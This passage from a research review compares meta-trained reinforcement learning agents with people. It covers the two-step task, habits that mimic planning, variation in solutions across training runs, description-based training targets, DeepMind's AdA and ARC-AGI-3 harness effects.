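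Fang and Rajan began by decoding the value of the agent's current position from the network's activity. In the grid, the decoded value matched straight-line distance to the reward better than it matched the return available through the permitted moves, so the agent seemed to be representing geometry rather than the values a standard model-free method would estimate. In the branching maze, the decoded value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

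They then blocked the agent's access to parts of its memory. The agent could still choose correctly without its memories of the places between its position and the reward, which it should have needed if it planned its route when choosing an action. Blocking memory gives stronger evidence than decoding because it tests which information the agent needs.

Fang and Rajan propose that the network uses a different strategy in each environment. In the grid, it combines the remembered moves into a map, calculates the direction from its position to the reward, and moves that way. In the branching maze, only six positions require a move to the left or right branch. Everywhere else, until the network reaches the reward, the best action is to go back towards the root. The network appears to mark memories that lie on the path from the root to the reward. When it has to act, it searches for a marked memory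 of its current position, and goes back if there is none. Restricting the last layer to memories of the current position did not change the network's choices, but restricting it further to memories off the marked path made them worse.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the agent's method is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, which inferred planning from behaviour. But marking a path backwards from the reward resembles planning done in advance, so the experiments mainly rule out planning at the moment of choice. The results also come from one network per environment, the best of several training runs. A recurrent network might solve the same mazes differently, because it can't retrieve separate memories.

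### The limits of small tasks

All these comparisons with an exactly optimal agent use small tasks, because researchers must be able to calculate both the right belief and the best action. The optimal agents in the bandit and Tiger tasks track at most ten numbers. None of the tasks contains a rule like the copy rule in the tile game, so the results don't show whether networks represent such rules compactly.

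Alchemy might allow a larger test, because its ideal observer already tracks a belief about the chemistry that researchers could compare with a network's hidden state. The observer's actions would be a less certain standard, because it doesn't plan beyond the current trial. Mikulik and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't require either agent to be optimal, so researchers could use it to compare two trained networks, even on tasks where no one can calculate the best strategy. The main difficulty would be finding test episodes that cover enough of the experiences the networks could have.

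## Different strategies with the same score

Researchers look for patterns of choice that distinguish one strategy from another when they can't calculate an optimal learner's beliefs, and in most studies of people. The best-known test is the two-step task, which psychologists designed to detect planning. A recurrent network produced the pattern expected of a planner in 2016, but a learner can also produce that pattern without planning.

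### The two-step task

At the first step of each trial, the player chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state X and action B to state Y. In the original version, 30% of trials have a rare transition, in which the action leads to the other state. The player then makes a second choice, which may earn a reward. The reward probabilities drift between 25% and 75%.

Rare transitions are the informative ones. Suppose the player chooses A, lands in Y and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner gives the credit to A and tends to repeat it. A planner works out that B is the more reliable way back to Y, and tends to switch. Researchers therefore measure how often players repeat their first-step choice after each kind of trial:

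| Result after choosing A | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state X, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Rare state Y, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Usual state X, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare state Y, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A |

Wang and colleagues trained an RL² network on a version with ten trials per episode. The usual transition had a probability of 0.75 in every episode. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities were assigned at random at the start of each episode. The trained network showed the planner's pattern, even though its training algorithm was model-free. Wang and colleagues called this surprising, but warned that the pattern could have other explanations.

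### The same choices without planning

The warning refers to *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulated two players that never look ahead. One, called "reward-as-cue", chooses A after a reward in X or a failure in Y, and B after a failure in X or a reward in Y. Its choices match the planner's column in the table. The player doesn't need to know where A and B lead, because its choice depends only on whether it last ended up in X or Y and whether it was rewarded there.

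The other player, called "latent-state", applies Bayes' rule to all its past results to estimate which state is currently richer. It then always chooses A if X is richer and B if Y is richer.

Both strategies would do well in Wang and colleagues' version. The table gives the expected number of rewards in a ten-trial episode (an original calculation):

| Player | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5.00 |
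| Repeats an action after a reward, otherwise switches | 5.72 |
| Counts successes and failures for each action, ignoring the states | 6.12 |
| Reward-as-cue | 6.44 |
| Works out which state is richer, then applies the fixed rule | 6.69 |
| Works out which state is richer, then plans how to reach it | 6.69 |

Reward-as-cue earns 96% as much as the planner. The last two players make identical choices on every trial if they break ties the same way, so no analysis of choices in this task could tell them apart. The transitions never change between episodes, so meta-training can store the fixed rule in the network's weights. The network may still be planning, but this task doesn't require it.

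Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the results from people, who typically play about 200 trials after being told how the task works. They expect the habits to develop only with long practice, because a player has to see the richer state change many times before noticing the pattern. A meta-trained network gets a great deal of practice and isn't told how the task works, so such habits are a much more plausible explanation for its results.

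### When a simple learner seems to plan

Akam and colleagues found a separate problem with the usual analysis: the original task barely rewards planning. In their simulations, a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning. Wang and colleagues based their version of the task on that paper's recommendations. Akam and colleagues designed their own "reduced" task, in which the usual transition occurs on 80% of trials and reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 swap every 50 trials. In that task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

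But in the reduced task, the model-free learner also repeated its choice more often after a rewarded usual transition than after a rewarded rare one, as a planner would. It had no information about transitions, so the difference must have existed before the trial began:

1. The learner tends to choose the better action when it already strongly prefers that action. Its worse choices come more often when its preference is weak.
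2. After the better action, a rewarded usual transition has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a rewarded rare one 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. After the worse action, both have probability 0.16.
3. Rewarded rare transitions therefore mostly follow worse choices, which the learner held only weakly and is more likely to abandon.

The remedy is to add a term to the statistical analysis that records whether the player had chosen the better action. With this term included, the model-free learner no longer showed a false sign of planning. The planner's sign of planning remained, but at about two-thirds of its previous size.

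Wang and colleagues' version has an even sharper contrast between good and bad states, so it could produce the same artefact. But a simple model-free learner would also repeat its choices more often after rewards in general, and Wang and colleagues describe their network's profile as "perfectly model-based". The artefact is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. The habits in the previous table remain possible explanations.

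### Looking further back

Reward-as-cue is easy to detect with a longer record of trials, because only the last trial affects its choices. A planner's choices also depend on earlier trials, whose influence gradually weakens the further back they are. The latent-state player shows the same decline, so Akam and colleagues had to fit complete models of each strategy to the choices. Each model best fitted the data simulated from its own strategy, but the differences in fit were small even with 100,000 trials per player.

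A good fit of this kind is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. The simulated planner updated only the value of the state it had just visited, while the latent-state player also treated a reward in X as evidence against Y. The fits could reflect this difference in learning. A planner with the latent-state player's beliefs would make the same choices as that player.

### Equal scores, different exploration

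People and meta-trained networks can also reach similar scores in different ways. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) compared them on a four-armed bandit task with payoffs that drift over time, in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*. They trained 24 recurrent network designs by reinforcement learning and froze the weights for the test. The human data came from 31 men who had each played 300 trials. The best design, an LSTM with noise in its internal computations, scored about as well as the men.

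Tuzsus and colleagues then fitted the same 21 models to the choices of the men and the networks. The men were more likely to choose an arm if they were uncertain about its current payoff, which is a way of seeking information. The networks showed no such tendency, and they were more likely than the men to repeat earlier choices regardless of reward.

Those two results are easy to confuse, because a player that keeps repeating its choices rarely tries uncertain arms. Some of the fitted models had separate terms for repetition and uncertainty, which makes the difference in exploration more convincing. The study is direct evidence that a meta-trained network can match people's scores without exploring as they do, though only on one task.

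### Identical settings, different solutions

Two networks can reach the same score in different ways, just as a person and a network can. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021), 400 networks learned each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses, "ready" and "set", between 20 and 50 steps apart, and had to produce a "go" pulse the same number of steps after "set".

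Networks with identical settings learned this task in different ways. One network's activity followed a single path for both waiting periods. The ready pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in training, and the set pulse moved the activity back to an earlier point on the path. In another network, the set pulse sent the activity to a separate region, so it followed a different path in each period.

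Both networks were accurate on the training intervals but behaved differently on longer ones. If the set pulse came too late, the first network's countdown ran out and it produced a go pulse anyway. The second network's activity cycled until the set pulse arrived. Turner and colleagues reduced each network's activity to a small diagram of its possible states and the inputs that moved it between them. The 400 networks' solutions varied, but they reduced to only a few different diagrams.

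Turner and colleagues used supervised learning, which compares the network's output with a known correct answer during training. All the studies of differences between training runs described below did the same, except the meta-learning experiments by Mikulik and colleagues. Supervised results show what can happen in meta-reinforcement learning, but not how common it is. A reinforcement learning agent's early choices affect which experiences it later trains on, so separate runs could differ more than in supervised learning. No one has measured the differences between RL² runs on a comparable scale.

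### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Even if many runs agree, other solutions may exist. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, using ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, all 40 found essentially the same solution. Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network with the loss

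$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,S(R_{\text{new}},R_{\text{old}}).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary task error. $S$ measures how well weighted sums of the new network's activity can predict an ordinary network's activity, leaving out the activity that directly determines the output. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A third network can then train with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

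The penalty is based on how well the old network's activity can be predicted from the new network's. If the prediction ran from old to new, the new network could reduce the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity that the old network couldn't predict. Predicting from new to old prevents this, because the old solution would still be present in the new network's activity and the penalty would remain.

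In one task, the network had to store an angle and report it later. Ordinary networks stored the angle as a steady pattern of activity, while the first alternative network used a pattern that kept rotating. The alternative did much worse than the ordinary networks when the memory period was short, but better when the period took up most of the trial and the inputs were very noisy. On the other two tasks, the second alternative network did moderately better than ordinary ones under heavy noise.

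Ordinary networks usually did better in the conditions they had trained on, which may be why training produces their solution. The evidence for the alternatives' advantages comes from individual networks, so it doesn't establish that such solutions are generally more robust. But the alternatives show that agreement between 40 runs is poor evidence that a task has only one workable solution.

### What makes solutions more alike

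Researchers call the variety of solutions to one task "solution degeneracy". In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured it in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. Among networks with similar training error, they compared how activity changed over time, the weights, and how widely errors varied when trials or memory delays were twice as long.

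| Change | Activity | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features rather than using the random ones it started with. The result for larger networks holds only when feature learning is equally strong at every size. Enlarging a standard network without other changes tends to weaken feature learning, which can make activity differ more between training runs.

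Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the memory delay or requiring an extra output. In one task, the network had to report which of two pulses was larger. When it also had to report the size of the difference, separate training runs produced networks with more similar activity and more similar errors on longer delays. The extra output presumably ruled out solutions that kept too little information about the pulses.

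In the second row of the table, stronger feature learning made the networks' activity on their training tasks more similar but their errors on longer trials more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Examining networks on those tasks alone can therefore be misleading. The behavioural measure can also miss differences between networks, because two networks can have the same average error while failing on different trials.

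These findings suggest ways to make RL² runs more consistent, but consistent runs may all have learned the same shortcut. Huang and colleagues also leave open whether the four factors favour one strategy over another in tasks with several clearly different solutions. We would need to know this to compare the agents with people.

### Where separate runs converge

Networks trained on some tasks regularly reach the same solution. In the flip-flop task, for example, a network receives occasional positive and negative pulses on three channels and must keep reporting the sign of the last pulse on each. There are eight possible answers, and all 40 of Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks learned eight stable patterns of activity, arranged like the corners of a cube.

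By contrast, *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* (Murray, 2025) describes networks that solved an apparently simple sum in several ways. Each network received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and had to report whether their total was divisible by three. In some networks, the internal state moved around a cycle, and each number shifted it by a fixed amount. In others, it moved along a line or between points on a grid. The 90 networks covered 18 combinations of settings, with five runs each, so chance differences between runs explain only part of this variety.

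Task complexity doesn't fully explain why some tasks produce one solution and others several. Huang and colleagues found that harder versions of the same task made networks' activity more alike, but the flip-flop task has more uniform solutions than the sum task, even though Murray considers it the simpler of the two. He leaves the reason open.

*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed several internal structures as they learned to switch between rhythms. In most runs, though, the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm remained relatively separate from the rest.

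The closest evidence for meta-learning comes from Mikulik and colleagues' near-optimal networks. Near-optimal training runs must produce similar outputs on the prediction tasks, but they can differ on bandits with several optimal policies.

### How to separate strategies with equal scores

Each of the available tests needs something different:

| Test | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
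| Compare choices after particular events | Many trials, and events to which the strategies respond differently | Earlier preferences can look like responses to the event |
| Fit a model of each strategy | A precise model of every candidate, and often thousands of trials | The real strategy may not be among the candidates |
| Change the task after training | A change that leads the strategies to different choices | Failure may only reflect what the agent learned to expect |
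| Examine or alter the hidden state | Access to the network | Information may be present but unused |
| Repeat the training | Many runs with the same settings | All the runs may share a bias |

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) identify strategies without first listing candidates. They train a very small network, often with one to four units, to predict an individual's choices, then examine how each result changes the network's preference. On data from simulated players with known strategies, these networks predicted choices as well as the models that had generated the data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per individual to outperform standard models. For one mouse, 350 trials were enough when a larger network had first learned from all the animals. Trials are hard to collect from people, but researchers can generate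 as many as they want from a trained agent.

For the two-step task, Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to Y. The place of the last reward then no longer determines the best action, but a planner can adapt by learning the new transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a version of the task with such reversals.

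Reversals are a less decisive test of a meta-trained network. The task has only two possible richer states and two possible sets of transitions, so the network could learn the right action for each of the four combinations. A stricter test would train the network on only three combinations and test it on the fourth. If it succeeded there and responded to rare transitions as a planner does, that would be good evidence that it combines what it has learned about rewards and transitions. Failure would be less informative, because even a Bayes-optimal agent for the three training combinations would assign the fourth zero probability.

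Researchers need to analyse each training run separately, whichever test they use. Suppose half the networks trained on Wang and colleagues' task learned reward-as-cue and the other half learned to weigh all the results in an episode equally. The pooled choices would depend strongly on the last trial and more weakly on earlier ones. They would look like the choices of a learner that gradually forgets old results, although none of the networks learned to do that.

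## Experiments that change the training or the architecture

The tests in the previous section can show which strategy an agent has learned. To find out what makes a human-like strategy more likely, researchers have to change the agent or its training and test it again. The first tile experiment added a convolutional layer, which improved the agent's play, but the agent still did worse than people on rule-generated boards. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) kept a similar network but gave it something extra to learn. Some versions of the agent then did better on the boards that suited people and worse on the control boards.

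### Boards made by people

The boards in this experiment had only 4×4 tiles and were meant to reflect people's own expectations rather than a grammar. Kumar and colleagues used Gibbs sampling again to generate them, but with people making the choices instead of a neural network. Each of 272 participants saw boards with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board fit "a very simple rule". The completed board then went to another participant with a different tile covered. Each of the 100 chains started from a random board and went through all 16 tiles 15 times, for a total of 24,000 choices. The researchers selected the 500 most frequent boards for the next stage.

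They made the controls as before, with a small network that had learned to fill in hidden tiles on the human-generated boards. The controls averaged 7.4 red tiles and the human-generated boards averaged 8.4. This difference was not significant (p = 0.12), but it is nearly half a standard deviation. In an ordinary t-test, a difference of that size would give the same p-value with about 23 boards of each kind (this report's calculation), so the test may have used too few boards to detect a real mismatch.

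The game and the scoring relative to the nearest-neighbour heuristic were the same as before. If $\bar z$ is a player's average score, with lower values better, the measure of human likeness is the gap

$$G=\bar z_{\text{control}}-\bar z_{\text{human-generated}}.$$

People did better on the human-generated boards than on the controls, so their gap was positive. The plain RL² agent's gap was negative, although it had trained for a million episodes on human-generated boards and never on controls. Both differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The reversal seen in the earlier tile experiments therefore also appears on smaller boards, without an explicit rule, and with a different model-free training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

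### Descriptions and programs as training targets

Kumar and colleagues then asked a new group of people to describe the 500 boards in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. They collected 9 to 12 descriptions of each board and used a pretrained language model to convert each description into an embedding of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For comparison, they also generated synthetic descriptions that listed only the row and column of every red tile.

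They also used DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, to find a program for each board. The programs moved a pen around the grid using six basic commands, such as moving forward, turning left and lifting the pen. One version of DreamCoder had only these commands. The other could also add a sequence of commands to a library as a new command when the sequence kept appearing in successful programs. One learned command drew a U shape, which people also named in their descriptions. A neural network inside DreamCoder learns to suggest programs for a board, and its internal activity served as the embedding.

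Libraries made DreamCoder's programs shorter, just as people's descriptions were shorter than the synthetic ones. Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder had a library, and the correlation was significantly stronger with a library than without one (p = 0.0034).

During training, the agent had to predict the embedding $\psi$ of the complete board while most of its tiles were still covered. The loss was

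$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+c\,\operatorname{MSE}(\hat\psi_\theta,\psi),$$

where $\hat\psi_\theta$ is the agent's prediction, MSE is the mean squared error, and $c$ was about 0.49. The prediction came from the layers that process the board before the LSTM, so the extra term directly shaped what those layers extracted from the visible tiles. The agent did not need a description or program to play.

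This extra term rewards a kind of belief about the covered tiles, because if two boards are equally likely given the visible tiles, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the midpoint of their embeddings. The embedding also determines how heavily each mistake is penalised. A target that lists tile colours penalises every wrong tile equally, whereas one based on descriptions can penalise a mistake more when it turns a square into something people would no longer call a square.

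### Which targets made the agent more human-like

Kumar and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times and tested it on human-generated boards and controls that it had not trained on:

| Extra training target | Boards on which the agent did better | p |
|---|---|---|
| None | Controls | < 0.0001 |
| Colours of all the tiles | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | Controls | 0.0016 |
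| People's descriptions | Human-generated | < 0.0001 |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with a library | Human-generated | < 0.0001 |

The agent trained on people's descriptions scored highest on the human-generated boards. But it did worse than the plain agent on the controls (p = 0.021), so the descriptions did not just make it better at the game in general.

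The comparison targets matter because any extra target might help. The synthetic descriptions and the tile colours specify the whole board, so neither leaves out information that people's descriptions contain. Both improved the agent's play, but neither produced the human pattern. Embeddings from a network that had learned to predict hidden tiles also improved play on both kinds of board, without favouring the human-generated ones. Extra supervision alone therefore can't explain the result. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to abstraction, since people's descriptions and library commands both compress a board into reusable concepts.

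The language result may have another explanation. A language model trained on ordinary text may represent "a U shape" well but barely distinguish one list of coordinates from another. The synthetic descriptions might then be a poor target because the embedding lost their information, not because they lacked abstraction. The program comparison avoids this problem, but DreamCoder trains its network partly on boards drawn by random programs, so adding a library also changes the boards the network learns from. The two comparisons support each other because they have different weaknesses.

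Comparisons between extra targets are also fairer than those with the plain agent, because all the agents with an extra target used the same training settings. The plain agent's settings differed in batch size and several other respects.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agents used the same strategies as people. It compared average scores, without the analysis of individual clicks that revealed rule-breaking choices in the eight-rule experiment. An agent can also produce a larger gap by playing the controls badly, which it might do for reasons unrelated to people's.

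The experiment also doesn't explain how people acquire their bias, because the descriptions already contain it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions would be expensive in larger environments, and that each new domain would need its own basic commands for the programs. They had descriptions for only 500 boards, so an agent trained on those boards for a million episodes played each one at least 2,000 times on average. More varied training might have made the descriptions less necessary.

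### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) relied on a wide range of tasks instead of human descriptions. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team trained an agent called AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks in a simulated 3D world. AdA is now an older system, but Hoppmann and Scholz organise their 2026 survey around the developments that led to it.

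Each task combined a landscape, a goal and a set of "production rules". For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a purple cube with a black cube when the two touch. The game could hide a whole rule, one of its objects, or the condition that triggers it. Some rules were dead ends that destroyed objects the player needed. In a task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", the player had to hold a black cube, which didn't exist at the start. One hidden rule created the cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it.

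The player had several attempts, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could use what it had discovered. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, as in RL², but unlike RL² it trained with a model-based algorithm that also learned to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead. Its memory was a transformer that could draw on about 1,800 past steps, enough for six 40-second attempts.

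Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful for training, so the team used an automatic curriculum. It estimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score on each task, kept the tasks with the largest estimated shortfalls for further practice, and replaced them as the agent improved. The average difficulty rose during training, although the curriculum was not explicitly programmed to raise it.

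### How AdA compared with people

The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks kept out of training. Each person first did 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the world worked. People can't reset their memories, so each person played each test task only once, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. The score was the reward on the last attempt, as a share of what a version of AdA earned after further training on the test tasks.

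People and AdA both scored higher when they had more attempts, and AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. The team called this adaptation on a human timescale. That description is fair for the number of attempts within a task, but AdA's training took 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play even if each step was a single video frame.

The similar learning curves are weak evidence that people and AdA use the same strategy. People reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, and the tasks had no matched controls. Recordings of AdA show it trying different combinations of objects and then repeating the successful one more efficiently. This looks like testing hypotheses, but an agent that had learned a fixed order in which to try combinations could behave the same way.

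AdA and people had similar average scores, but the tasks that only one of them could solve show that their abilities differed. People could use one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training, while people have used tools all their lives. AdA solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks required difficult control of the character.

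### Effects of memory, size and number of tasks

The team also trained versions of AdA that differed in one respect at a time:

| Change | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network instead of a transformer | Much worse adaptation |
| Attention over stored activity added to the recurrent network | Most of the transformer's performance recovered |
| Random tasks instead of a curriculum | Much lower scores |
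| Transformer enlarged from 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially with more attempts |
| Memory lengthened from 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with more attempts |
| Pool enlarged from 200 million to 25 billion tasks | Higher scores, with a larger gain for the larger network |

The first two rows are directly relevant to recurrent agents. The team matched the networks for total size and concluded that a plain recurrent network could not adapt in this world. But the team trained each version only once, which it justified by the low variation it had seen between runs. Earlier work on hypernetworks also showed that a recurrent agent can do badly because of how its memory connects to its policy, so this result doesn't rule out every recurrent design.

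A larger network or a longer memory helped only with suitable training. A network with 265 million transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch. It did better when it also learned to imitate a smaller trained agent for the first four billion frames. Extending the memory did not help an agent trained on at most six attempts per task, but an agent trained on up to 24 attempts continued to improve over more than 30 minutes.

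These changes made AdA more capable, but the team didn't test whether they made its strategies more human-like. An agent could adapt much better without solving problems as people do.

### When variety leads to generalisation

An agent that trains on only a few tasks may learn just to recognise them, and not to generalise to new ones. Suppose a network that predicts coin tosses has trained on only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and another 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses of a new coin, its best prediction is an 80% chance of heads, because the 80% coin is far more likely than the 20% coin to produce that result. A network trained on coins of every kind should predict about 60%.

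*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers consistently move from memorising to generalising as the variety of training tasks increases. They did so both when estimating the contents of urns and when fitting straight-line relationships.

The range of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 transformers trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. The range was an angle between 15° and 180°, with larger angles allowing tasks to differ more:

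- With too few tasks, the networks did poorly on all new tasks.
- With many similar tasks, they did well on new tasks from the same range but poorly on tasks outside it.
- With many tasks spread over more than about 120°, they did well on both.

Adding layers to the network did not change the 120° threshold. More examples from a narrow family may therefore fail to prepare a network for a wider family, however large the network is.

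Training for longer can also make the problem worse. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model trained on 10 prompts got worse on new ones as training continued, while one trained on 100 kept improving. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that networks can memorise some of their training tasks even when those tasks are highly varied. One change to training sped up memorisation without affecting generalisation, and another delayed generalisation without affecting memorisation, which suggests the two depend on separate mechanisms.

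*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that can learn new features. Increasing the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 helped both learners with unfamiliar problems, but made the learner with fixed features less accurate on the tasks it had trained on.

All these studies used supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent that explores badly may never collect the information it needs, however varied its tasks are. There is less direct evidence from reinforcement learning, and it comes mainly from AdA's two task pools and from the scrambled grids of Grigsby and colleagues, where the RL² variant needed variety in both maps and rewards.

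More varied training also doesn't ensure that a network learns the rule behind its tasks. Generalisation in these studies means predicting well across a wider family of tasks, which a network can do using statistics alone. In the tile game, even the agent trained on all eight rules together mostly did no better on rule-generated boards than on controls. Eight rules is only a moderate increase in variety, though, and far more varied training might still help.

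### Other forms of memory

Newer agents address the memory problem with less computation than a standard transformer. METTA, from Najar and colleagues, whose small internal model keeps learning during a task, also stores one summary of each completed episode and uses attention to retrieve the relevant summaries in later episodes. After nine episodes of 500 steps, for example, it searches nine summaries instead of 4,500 steps.

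Najar and colleagues report that METTA achieved a success rate above 50% on Meta-World task families not included in its training. This is a stricter test than new goals within familiar families, and the result suggests that the memory's design affects how far adaptation extends. The result isn't directly comparable with MetaBFM's near-zero success on ML45, because the versions of the test may have differed. METTA received the goal's coordinates on these tests, so it had to work out what kind of task it faced but not where the goal was. The researchers ran the rival methods with their default settings, which may not have suited every task.

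In a maze with rewards only at the goal, METTA repeated fewer of its earlier routes than the transformer agents did. People might also avoid places they have already searched, but Najar and colleagues did not compare METTA with people.

Meta-training can give an agent useful general knowledge about a family of tasks. Fang and Rajan compared a meta-trained transformer with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, using the same records of exploration. Q-learning did worse than the transformer from positions that appeared in the record only after the last reward, because it had never seen a path from them to the reward. The transformer had apparently learned that moves can be reversed. This knowledge resembles a rule because it applies to every maze in the family. Mazes with one-way passages would test whether the transformer checks that a move is reversible or treats every move as reversible.

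### Large pretrained models

The Alchemy agents of 2021 and the tile agents were small networks trained from scratch, so their failures don't show what current systems are unable to do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, where the player has to explore, work out how the environment behaves and identify the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

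The model got that score with the Standard harness, one of the programs through which it can play. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this harness carries forward notes that the model selects. Another harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model scored 99.9% with the adapter, and 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model. As with AdA, access to past experience made a large difference.

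However, a high score on ARC-AGI-3, like a high score on a bandit task, doesn't identify the strategy behind it. A model might infer the rules of a game as a person would, or rely on statistical regularities from its much larger training set. We also can't infer from the score what a small recurrent network could do, since the models tested differ from it in architecture, size and training data.

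None of the studies described here tested a large pretrained model on both rule-generated tasks and matched controls, so they leave open whether such a model would share people's advantage on the rule-generated tasks. It might, because language models train on enormous amounts of human description, and a few thousand descriptions were enough to change the pattern of results in a small LSTM. A good test would use the copy rule with the cleaner controls suggested earlier, in which an unrelated pattern replaces the copy.
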